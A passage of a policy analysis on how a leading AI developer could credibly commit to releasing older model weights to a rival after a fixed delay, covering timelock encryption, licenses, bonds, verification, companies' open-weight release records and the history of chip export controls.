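A public randomness service can provide a more exact lock. The League of Entropy is a group of companies, universities and foundations that publishes random numbers for anyone to use, for example in lotteries. Its members run software called drand and hold shares of a secret key. Every few seconds they jointly sign the number of the current round, and the signature serves as the random number. When *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler) described the League, it had 23 nodes (the members' computers), and any 13 could produce a signature.

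Each future date corresponds to a round number. The signature for that round does not exist yet, but the sharer can already lock a file so that only this signature opens it. Let s be the League's secret key and G a public point on an elliptic curve. The League publishes P = sG. If H(ρ) is a point that stands for round ρ, the signature will be π = sH(ρ). The sharer picks a random number r, publishes U = rG and hides the file's key with

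e(P, H(ρ))^r

Here e is a pairing, a function that turns multipliers into exponents: e(xA, yB) = e(A, B)^(xy). After the League publishes π, anyone can calculate e(U, π). Both expressions equal e(G, H(ρ))^(rs), so the recipient can recover the file's key without knowing r or s.

Gailly and colleagues lock only a short key in this way and encrypt the file itself by ordinary means, so the method works even for a model larger than a terabyte. The sharer can also encrypt the model for one recipient first, so that only that recipient can read it after release. The League doesn't know which files people have locked, and its members could block one release only by stopping the service for everyone.

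According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controls enough of the League's nodes to reach the threshold can calculate every future signature, which would open all the locked files early. If too many nodes go offline (11 of 23, when the threshold is 13), no signatures appear until they return. Gailly and colleagues acknowledge that a quantum computer could also break the lock.

*drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a software flaw that could have let a rogue operator recover the secret key without attacking 13 nodes. The flaw let one operator send commands on behalf of the others, so a rogue operator could have expelled the other nodes in stages and lowered the threshold until its own nodes met it. A member reported the flaw in February 2025, after it had been in the software since June 2024, and the developers had a fix the next day. McClurg is confident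 that nobody exploited it on a major network, because an attack would have been obvious. The developers had missed the flaw even though they reviewed every line of the new version and had an auditor check the changes to its cryptography.

The League can also shut a network down. It launched one called fastnet in March 2023 and soon found that the network didn't comply with a technical standard. Romailler (2023) announced in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* that fastnet would close in December. Members would then delete their key shares, so files locked to later dates would never open. The League couldn't warn everyone affected because it didn't know who they were. It later postponed the closure to early 2024, according to drand's *quicknet is live* (2023). It then told users to move by October 31, 2024, according to drand.

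Romailler advised users to lock their files again on the new network. Under a sharing agreement, that would give the sharer a second chance to default, because it could decline to relock the model. The recipient therefore needs a service that will last at least as long as the delay. Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* lists maintenance of the League's software in a funding program, with milestones up to the end of 2026, but models due in 2028 would need the service for longer than that.

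Splitting the file's key among three services, so that any two can open the file, would reduce the risks of early release and of no release. If each service has a 2 percent chance of leaking its part early and a 2 percent chance of never publishing it, each risk falls from 2 percent with one service to about 0.12 percent with three, provided the services don't share software or funding.

A reliable date lock has a drawback for the sharer, because nobody can stop it. If testers discover two months after sealing that a model can help design a biological weapon, the lock will still open on schedule. Gailly and colleagues suggest a variant in which the service waits until a stated condition is met, then signs that condition instead of a date. The condition could include passing a safety test, but then somebody has to certify the result, and the sharer can pressure that person.

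### Licenses, laws and bonds

The Business Source License is a legal version of a date lock. The database company MariaDB introduced it for software with public source code but restricted commercial use. Each version converts to an open license on a date stated in advance, at most four years after its release. The conversion is automatic, and the company can't cancel it for a version it has already published.

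The Business Source License has not kept companies from changing the terms for later versions. Cockroach Labs, which makes a database, adopted it in 2019, with each version converting to an open license after three years. Versions from 2019 and 2020 have passed their conversion dates, but in 2024 the company announced that new versions would come under a proprietary license that never converts. In 2023, HashiCorp moved its Terraform software from an open license to the Business Source License with a four-year delay. Both changes applied only to future versions.

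A converting license would work poorly for AI weights because the recipient would have the files from the first day. A company with American customers might respect the restrictions until they expired, but a rival state could ignore them. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

A statute, unlike a license on a published version, can cover models that nobody has trained yet. Upadhyay and colleagues compare their proposal for compulsory small models to the rules for generic drugs, under which companies disclose information that lets competitors make copies once a patent expires. They propose enforcing this duty partly through US export law, with standard compliance reports that national AI safety institutes could audit. But the duty applies only to labs that release a frontier model, so it wouldn't cover a model kept in-house. Congress could also repeal the law, and a foreign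 recipient would probably have no right to sue if the government didn't enforce it.

Upadhyay and colleagues propose suspending future releases as a penalty, but this would do little to deter a lab that had decided to keep its best models for internal use. Under the Manhattan Institute proposal, a lab that missed a release would presumably lose its antitrust protection. It could accept that loss once it had a decisive model and no longer needed to cooperate with other labs. The penalty would be stronger if losing the protection also exposed the lab to lawsuits over its past cooperation.

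With a forfeitable bond, the sharer deposits money with a third party and loses it if it misses a delivery. Let W be what the sharer gains by withholding a model, F the size of the bond and q the chance that an arbitrator finds a breach and takes the money. The bond is large enough if

q × F > W

If withholding a model is worth $10 billion and q is 80 percent, the bond has to exceed $12.5 billion. In Gan's takeoff scenario, the delivery in month 24 raises the recipient's capability by about seven times as much as the one in month 12. If the value of withholding grew in proportion, the bond would have to be nearly $90 billion. At a return of 5 percent, tying up that money would cost the sharer over $4 billion a year. Even a bond that large might not work, because a company or state that expected to dominate the world economy would care little about losing it.

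The parties also have to decide who gets a forfeited bond. Paying the recipient would compensate it for the missing model but give it a reason to invent breaches. Paying a charity instead would remove that reason but leave the recipient uncompensated. A government would have to post its bond abroad, since it could seize a deposit held at home.

### Is the sealed file the real model?

A recipient can't see what is in a file it can't open. Rivest and colleagues point out that an outsider can check that the sharer split a key properly without knowing whether the message is junk. They say that proving something about the contents without revealing them is possible in principle but difficult.

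The simplest check is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the weights would almost certainly change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the sharer publishes the hash on the day it seals the file, the recipient can recalculate it after opening the file and see whether anyone altered the contents. The recipient can't tell from the hash whether the sharer sealed the right file.

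To confirm that the sealed file is the model the sharer sells or uses, a neutral tester has to examine it before sealing. The tester would load the weights, ask secret questions and compare the answers with those from the model in use. It would then calculate the hash, encrypt the same file itself and lock the key. If the tester only watched the sharer do this, the sharer might swap the file between the test and the encryption. But a tester that handles the unencrypted weights could leak them, so both sides have to trust it.

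Software escrow shows why such checks matter even when nobody is cheating. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that over 76 percent of the deposits it received for analysis were incomplete. The company sells verification, and customers may send it the deposits they already doubt, so the rate among all deposits could be lower. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services* lists a test of whether an encrypted deposit comes with its decryption keys. An AI deposit would also need the software that runs the model. Overly and Karlyn recommend that the supplier pay for verification if the deposit fails, which gives the supplier a reason to be careful.

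Even a thorough test can't reveal whether the sharer has a better model that it never mentioned, but training records can help. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could take one saved copy, repeat a short stretch of training on the recorded data and see whether the result closely matches the next copy. Repeating this at a few random points would let the inspector check that the records describe a real training run and estimate how much computing power it used. If the sharer's chips could have done much more work than the records account for, the sharer may have trained another model.

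These records show exactly how the sharer trains its models, which is more valuable to a rival than an old model. The sharer would therefore want a neutral inspector to examine them and tell the recipient only the conclusion.

### A rolling deposit

Like escrow, split keys, puzzles and date locks can bind only weights that already exist. The parties can partly work around this with a rolling deposit, in which the sharer seals each new model as soon as training ends. Overly and Karlyn recommend a similar arrangement for software, in which the supplier has to keep the deposited code up to date.

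Suppose the leader finishes a model every four months, starting with model A in January 2027, and each sealed model opens after twelve months. In January 2028 the leader finishes model D, sees that it is far better than the others, and stops sealing.

| Date | Leader finishes | Recipient opens | Still sealed if the leader continues | Still sealed if the leader stops at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A | Nothing | A | A |
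| May 2027 | B | Nothing | A, B | A, B |
| September 2027 | C | Nothing | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| January 2028 | D | A | B, C, D | B, C |
| May 2028 | E | B | C, D, E | C |
| September 2028 | F | C | D, E, F | Nothing |
| January 2029 | G | D, if sealed | E, F, G | Nothing |

The recipient still gets B and C on time, so it loses nothing until January 2029. If it knows that D exists, it can see in January 2028 that the leader hasn't sealed D, so it gets a year more warning than under a plain promise. It can use that year to expand its own research while deliveries continue.

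That protection always lasts as long as the delay. A four-month delay would give the recipient only four months of warning and one more model. A shorter delay makes the deliveries more useful but leaves the recipient less time to react when they stop.

A rolling deposit never covers the model that the leader has just trained or is still training, or any model after it. In this example, that model is D, the one the leader most wants to keep. The deposit therefore guarantees the release of ordinary models, but the leader can still choose whether to release the decisive one.

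The parties could leave less uncovered by sealing unfinished copies of a model during training, perhaps once a month. A leader that stopped cooperating would then withhold only the last month's progress on that model. But the last stages of training can improve a model a great deal in a short time, and the leader could start a separate run that the agreement doesn't cover.

A bond could also apply to sealing instead of delivery. The leader would forfeit the bond if it failed to seal a model within, say, two weeks of the end of training. The leader would then have test scores from training but little experience of what the model can do, so it may be less tempted to keep the model than it would be a year later. Outside testers would know even less, and they would have two weeks to find dangerous abilities before the leader sealed the model under a lock that nobody could stop from opening.

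The sharer also takes a new risk by sealing its newest models. If the recipient stores the encrypted files and somebody breaks the lock early, the recipient gets three models at once in this example, including the sharer's best. Under a plain promise, the sharer keeps the weights on its own machines until they are a year old.

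## Have companies kept their promises to release older models?

No company publishes its older frontier models on a regular schedule. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has come closest, because in 2025 it announced a general rule for releasing them. It has published two older models since 2024. Musk promised a third for about February 2026, but xAI had apparently not published it by December.

### xAI's rule for older models

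On March 11, 2024, Musk said xAI would publish its Grok model that week, and it did, about four months after launching Grok-1. xAI published the model in raw form, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, according to TechEBlog's *xAI Grok 2.5 Open-Source Model Hugging Face*. Grok-1 was good but not the best free model available. It scored 73 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while a Qwen model that Alibaba had published a month earlier scored about 77 percent.

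xAI set its general rule for releasing older models in February 2025, when it launched Grok 3. According to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals*, xAI planned to open earlier versions of Grok as soon as the latest one was fully mature, which Musk expected to take a few months for Grok 3. This is a delay of one generation, except that xAI alone decides when a model is mature.

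xAI published the older model six months later, in August 2025. Musk called it Grok 2.5, although the files on Hugging Face bear the name Grok 2. xAI had launched Grok 2 in August 2024 and updated it that December, so the model was between eight and twelve months old. By then xAI was already selling Grok 4, so the newly opened model was two generations behind and not one. It was also behind several free Chinese models. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* names Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leaders at the time.

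xAI also released less of Grok 2 than its age might suggest. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists only the weights of the finished assistant, with no raw version, no training code and no information about the training data. Outsiders could run the assistant and adjust it, but a lab that wanted to train it in a different direction would probably have preferred the raw version, which xAI had provided for Grok-1.

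When Musk announced the release, he said xAI would open Grok 3 "in about 6 months". On February 8, 2026, with the six months nearly over, an X user asked him whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes". He was only repeating the pledge, though TechBriefly (2026) described his answer as fulfilling it.

xAI does not seem to have released Grok 3 since then, though the only evidence is that the press, which covered the Grok 2.5 release widely, has not reported it. In July 2026 xAI did publish the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, after researchers found that the tool had been copying users' entire projects to xAI's servers (Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) describes the complaints). The published code does not include Grok 4.5, the model the tool runs on.

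Musk's promise should have been easy to keep, because Grok 3 was already six months old at the time and xAI only had to upload the files.

A rival that had planned around xAI's releases would have seen the delay grow from four months for Grok-1 to at least eight months for Grok 2 and at least 22 for Grok 3. But it wouldn't have lost much, because open models were close behind the closed frontier by late 2025. Even if xAI had released Grok 3 on time, the year-old model would probably have been well behind the best open models.

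### Promises about new and current models

Other companies have promised to open new models or their current ones, usually with a much shorter delay.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early exception. In February OpenAI announced the model but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI had not committed to these dates. It watched for misuse after each release and reported no strong evidence of it. The last stage of the delay probably achieved little, since two researchers at Brown University had published a replica of the full model in August.

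OpenAI did not release another open language model for six years. At the end of March 2025 it promised one "in months", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests. The two gpt-oss models came out in early August. OpenAI had built them for open release and had never sold them. It said the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, a small closed model from April, on reasoning tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked the larger one behind open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

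The gpt-oss release suggests an alternative to sharing an older model itself. A sharer could train a new model to about the level of last year's and give that away. The recipient would get similar abilities without seeing the design of anything the sharer sells. A sharer worried about its secrets might prefer this, but the recipient would need to check that the substitute was as good.

Meta used to publish its Llama models as soon as it launched them. It did this with two Llama 4 models in April 2025. The same day, it previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which apparently never came out. That summer its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a letter that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted in ProductGeeks, *Meta is getting personal..again*). In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model and said it hoped to open future versions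 (Fortune, 2026).

On August 10, 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks". It released them on October 15, more than nine weeks later, as Muse Spark Open. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) cites a report that this is version 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had released version 1.1 on July 9, so version 1.2 was at most a little over three months old when its weights came out.

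Meta promised to open its best model, which in August was Muse Spark 1.2. By October it had launched a better one, Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. The model it opened was therefore its second best, an unannounced lag of one generation. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, and TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that he would welcome foreign developers adopting its core principles.

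A delay of two or three months is shorter than any closed American lab is likely to offer, but Chinese labs probably gained little from Meta's release. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one programming benchmark, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, though Meta's model was better at choosing and using tools. Mistral reports that it scored 6 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another programming test, compared with 21 for Kimi K3 and 40 for GLM-5.3. Mistral competes with Meta, but it credits these results to Artificial Analysis. A short delay matters much less when the company sharing the model is not at the frontier.

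Moonshot and Mistral each announced an exact date for releasing the weights of their current flagship models. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, set a release date for the weights later that month, and met it. Mistral opened Large 4 to customers on October 6 and said the weights would follow on October 27. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* says the company confirmed that date. The weights appeared on October 29, two days late.

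news.at's *Mistral Large 4* counts Mistral's promise as kept, because it reports the deadline as the end of the month. Users also got a better model than the one Mistral had previewed. Three more weeks of training had raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28 to 41 percent, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, which put it just ahead of GLM-5.3. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Chinese open models were still ahead.

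Mistral was much slower to follow through when its statements were vague. In May 2025 it said it was working on something "large" over the next few weeks and hinted that it would be open (Willison, 2025). It released its next large open model, Mistral Large 3, in December.

| Model | Promise | Due | Weights published | Age of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full version) | No firm promise | No date | November 2019 | 9 months |
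| Grok-1 | March 2024 | The same week | March 2024 | 4 months |
| Grok 2 | February 2025 | In a few months | August 2025 | 8–12 months |
| gpt-oss | March 2025 | "In months" | August 2025 | New |
| Mistral Large 3 | May 2025 (a hint) | In a few weeks | December 2025 | New |
| Grok 3 | August 2025 | About February 2026 | Apparently not by December 2026 | At least 22 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026, on the date | Under 3 weeks |
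| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | In a few weeks | October 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 6, 2026 | October 27, 2026 | October 29, 2026 | 3 weeks |

Companies that named a day or a week for a release met it or missed it by two days. Those that spoke of weeks or months usually took longer than that implied. An exact date may help because everyone can see when a company misses it. But companies probably name a day only when a model is almost ready, so this is weak evidence that writing a date into a longer-term agreement would make them release models on time.

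### What the licenses hold back

A company can publish weights on time and still restrict what others do with them.

| Release | License | Selling access to the model | Using it to train others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1, gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer, Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Grok 2 | xAI Community License | Only under xAI's rules | Forbidden for large models |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own license | Larger companies need a separate license | Allowed |
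| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral's own license | Needs a separate license | Further training allowed |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software license that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. The other three licenses limit who may sell access to the model. Meta's limit applies to companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, which contrasts this with DeepSeek's permissive terms. Companies set these limits because if any cloud company can sell access to a model, its maker can't charge much more than the cost of running it. Restricting those sales lets the maker give away the weights of a model it still wants to sell.

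The most important restriction for a rival developer is in the Grok 2 license. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the license allows research and non-commercial use but prohibits using Grok 2 to develop or train other large AI models. This rules out much of what a competitor would want to do with an older model, such as distilling it. But the ban mostly restrains the companies least likely to steal from xAI.

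xAI and Mistral both tightened their terms between one release and the next. Mistral had published Large 3 under Apache 2.0 only ten months before it previewed Large 4. A recipient that was promised "open" models would have had no ground for complaint in either case, so a sharing agreement would need to fix the license as well as the date.

### Why the leading labs keep their retired models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdraw older flagship models from sale without publishing the weights, though in the cases they have discussed, they don't destroy the weights. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, Altman said the company would keep its weights on a special hard drive for future historians. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. It said it retires models because offering many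 at once is costly and complex, and that it wants to be able to bring some back. Google publishes a separate family of smaller models, Gemma, built with the same research as its closed Gemini models.

These companies would therefore need little storage or computing power to publish a retired model. Their stated objections are about control and competition. Amodei's point that a developer can never recall published weights applies equally to old and new models. OpenAI cited both competition and safety in 2023, when it declined to describe how it had built GPT-4. PYMNTS traces OpenAI's closed policy to an earlier $1 billion investment from Microsoft, which gave Microsoft's cloud customers exclusive access to the models. An investor with rights like that could block a release the developer wanted to make.

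The safety objection weakens as free models catch up. If anyone can already download a Chinese model as capable as a retired American one, publishing the American model adds little danger, unless it is unusually good at something harmful. The competitive objection may last longer, since a retired model would still be useful to distillers and may share design choices with its successor. Someone with the weights could also search at leisure for ways around the model's safeguards, some of which might work on the newer model.

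Some customers may also want to keep using an old model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. If OpenAI had released the weights, another company could have offered GPT-4o to those users instead.

### Do companies wait until a model has lost its value?

Grok 2 fits this suspicion well, because xAI had replaced it twice and better models were already free. Muse Spark 1.2 fits it less well. Meta had launched a better model by the time it published the weights, but it still used the license to protect its sales of the older one.

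Loss of value is not enough to make a company publish a model, though. xAI has still not published Grok 3, which was a year old on the promised date and has lost more value since. A company has little reason to withhold an obsolete model, but it also gets little attention for publishing one, and it still has to prepare the files, check them for safety and settle the license. Neglect may explain the missed date as well as a deliberate decision to withhold the model would.

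Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 are the opposite kind of exception, because each company published what was then its best model. Both companies use openness to win customers. Mistral sells to governments and businesses that want to run a model on their own machines, so it has to give them the weights. Meta has different motives. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* points out that Meta earns its money from advertising and doesn't depend on selling models, and Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors.

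Whether a company releases an older model probably depends less on the model's age than on whether the company expects to gain from the release when the date arrives. The record of Moonshot and Mistral is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic would do. OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their revenue by selling access to models that nobody else has, and theirs are the older models a rival would most want. Neither has promised to publish a retired flagship, so there is no record of how either would behave once such a promise became expensive to keep.

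## Have states managed to keep a rival a fixed distance behind?

Chipmaking is where governments have most openly tried to control how far behind a rival stays, because the industry counts progress in generations. Around 2000, American officials aimed to keep China at least two generations behind, but by 2002 it was only about one behind.

A fixed-lag offer promises that the recipient will be at most a set distance behind, while an export control is meant to keep a rival at least a set distance behind. The history of chip export controls is therefore better evidence about whether a leader can protect its lead, and how a rival reacts to second-best technology, than about whether a leader would keep delivering older models.

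### Two generations behind in chipmaking

A chip's feature size is the size of its smallest components, measured in microns (thousandths of a millimeter). Smaller features allow more powerful chips. In the 1990s the industry counted each reduction, such as from 0.35 to 0.25 microns, as a new generation.

The feature sizes below come from *Export Controls*, an April 2002 comparison of the two countries by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress. The last column is an estimate that assumes each generation cut the feature size by 28 percent, the average of the last three American steps.

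| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1 |

GAO estimates the gap shrank from between seven and ten years to two years or less. The table suggests that it first grew, then closed quickly after the mid-1990s.

Two senior officials told GAO in March 2001 that they used export licenses to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the state of the art. No regulation mentioned this, and the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that it was policy. But Commerce wrote in its comments on GAO's draft report that certain exports were limited to two generations behind. American companies complained that they couldn't tell why the government approved some sales and refused others.

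The gap closed partly because the Chinese government made chipmaking a priority and attracted foreign companies with free land and low taxes. Of the eight newest major chip plants in China, five were joint ventures with foreign companies and three were entirely foreign-funded. The foreign companies brought modern equipment and trained their Chinese staff.

The United States was also alone in trying to prevent this. It coordinated export controls with 32 other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but none of them worried about China buying chipmaking equipment, and members could allow sales that another member had refused. In 1998 the US government stopped the American company Emcore from selling a Chinese institute a machine that can make chips for missiles and satellites. A German competitor, Aixtron, then sold the institute an equivalent one.

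The United States did not enforce its own practice very strictly either. From 1997 to 2000 it reviewed license applications for nearly $1.6 billion of chipmaking equipment and materials for China, and refused about half a percent by value. American officials had gone five years without checking how Chinese buyers used the equipment. Companies from the United States, Europe and Japan sold China machines that could make chips less than two generations behind the most advanced.

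Buyers could also improve on what they bought. Experts told GAO that plants designed for features of 0.18 to 0.25 microns could be tuned to make features of 0.13 to 0.18 microns, roughly another generation ahead. Retraining an older AI model similarly shortens the recipient's effective lag.

After 2002 the gap stopped shrinking and held for six years at half the distance American officials had wanted. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that China was still about one generation, or one to two years, behind. Its best plant made chips with features of 65 nanometers (0.065 microns), while American companies had reached 45. The gap probably held partly because China's best chipmakers still depended on American, European and Japanese equipment, so they could advance about as fast as their suppliers let them.

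Even a firm two-generation gap in chipmaking might have protected the United States less than it seemed to. In 2002 the American F-22 fighter used a processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations older than the chips China could make. Defense experts told GAO that China's main difficulty was turning good components into reliable weapons.

### From a set lead to the largest possible lead

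In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the idea of keeping a fixed lead. He described the old approach as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

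Sullivan's main reason was that these technologies are foundational. Progress in computing leads to discoveries in almost every science and helps modernize armed forces, so a small lead in chips can affect many other fields. He also described a competitor determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit to do it. Finally, he cited that year's restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls can harm an adversary and weaken its forces over time, as well as prevent sales.

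Sullivan objected to the goal itself and did not mention that the old practice had failed to keep China two generations behind. The speech shows how quickly a policy of this kind can end. Officials had followed the practice for years without writing it down, so no law or agreement prevented them from dropping it.

### Selling China older Nvidia chips

The Trump administration partly returned to the earlier approach. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed a weaker chip called the H20 to stay within American export limits. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

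In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025). The US government would take 25 percent of the value of the sales. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the rule that followed in January, under which officials would judge each application separately instead of presuming a refusal. Chips had to pass independent testing in the United States, and Nvidia could send China no more than half as many as it sold to American customers for use in the United States.

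The Trump administration argued that selling H200 chips to China would weaken Chinese chipmakers. Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China* reports that Trump expected the sales to reduce demand for chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Officials led by David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said American supplies would discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called large exports a strategic mistake because a shortage of chips was "the one thing holding China back in AI."

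At the time, the H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell family (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). By November 2026 it was two generations behind, because Nvidia had moved on to the Rubin family (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Nvidia had asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China but never received it. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip allowed and that he expected no change (International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*).

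Washington had therefore approved a specific chip rather than setting a fixed lag. Under such a rule, the gap grows with every new generation until officials allow a newer chip. A fixed lag would have required them to allow Blackwell once Rubin was on sale.

### How Beijing responded

China's government did not want its companies to rely on these chips. In 2025 officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and in some cases banned them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) describes Nvidia's data-center chip sales to China that quarter as essentially nil.

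Chinese companies wanted the H200 much more, but Beijing hesitated. In December 2025 it held emergency meetings about whether to allow imports. One proposal would have required companies to buy a certain number of Chinese chips with every H200 (Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025)). In January China agreed to import several hundred thousand. By May Washington had approved about ten buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing because the buyers had pulled back after advice from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that Beijing feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through American territory on the way to China.

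In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips had begun but were "very few" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). That month, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of the chips for training AI models. The total might be below 200,000, and the companies were to prefer Chinese chips for running finished models.

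Nobody has published a count of the H200s in China. In November 2026, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cited two unnamed people who said about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the previous few months, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities.

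The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. For the quarter to October 25, the company reported $2.4 billion of sales to China of the whole chip family that includes the H200. Prices given by CNA suggest that a server with eight H200s had cost about $300,000 in China a year earlier, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips, and at half that price it would buy fewer than 130,000. Few could have arrived earlier, because Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that only a very small quantity had reached the mainland or Hong Kong by July. Either most of the stockpile did not yet count as sold, or the figure is too high. The number in use on the mainland is probably in the tens of thousands.

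On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason, but American scrutiny of its Chinese business had grown. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts the lost sales at about 2 percent of the company's revenue.

### Does second-best technology slow a rival's own program?

The H200 did not really test this, because so few of the chips arrived. Beijing seems to have shared the American view that imports could slow China's chipmakers, and it restricted them partly for that reason. A country has reason to refuse an offer that is openly meant to weaken its own program. The non-nuclear states that took civilian technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, but China had made no such promise about chips. Fixed-lag sharing is also meant to make a rival try less hard, so Chinese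 officials might be just as suspicious of older American models.

China would probably have continued its chip program whatever chips Washington allowed it to buy. In 2014, years before the American controls on AI chips, it adopted a plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030 (Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*). The controls may still have made the program more urgent. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies intensified their work on AI chips after 2022 and that Huawei made significant progress.

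In July, Beijing reportedly compromised by allowing American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while protecting the market in which Chinese chips are good enough. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price above $35 billion. China might treat shared AI models the same way, accepting them where its own are weak while continuing to support its own laboratories.

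The earlier trade in chipmaking equipment offers somewhat better evidence, because China accepted it. In 2002 Chinese-made equipment was not good enough for modern plants. By 2008 China could build some advanced types, but its best chipmakers still relied on foreign machines. Ready access to imports may have slowed Chinese toolmakers, although the machines are also very hard to build. The imports also helped Chinese chipmakers close most of the gap.

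Supplying a rival with a technology can slow its work on its own version but speed up everything it makes with that technology. McGuire objects to selling H200 chips to China because, even if the sales hurt Huawei, they would help Chinese AI labs. Similarly, access to an older frontier model could give a lab less reason to train its own model of that standard while speeding up its research on better ones.

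A rival may also get the best technology in other ways. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their makers trained them on Blackwell chips despite the ban. A lab that can smuggle or rent some of the best chips has less need to buy older ones legally.

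### Taiwan's generation rule

Taiwan uses a similar margin to protect itself. Its government limits how advanced a process Taiwanese chipmakers may use in their plants abroad. The limit mainly affects TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Officials have called the rule "N-1", where N is the newest process in use at home and plants abroad must use a process at least one generation older. In late 2025 they began to speak of "N-2", a margin of two generations.

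Taiwan's margin keeps the most valuable work and the best engineers on the island, and it gives other countries a reason to care about Taiwan's security. Unlike the American rule on the H200, Taiwan's rule sets a limit that rises when TSMC starts using a newer process at home, so its plants abroad may then become more advanced too.

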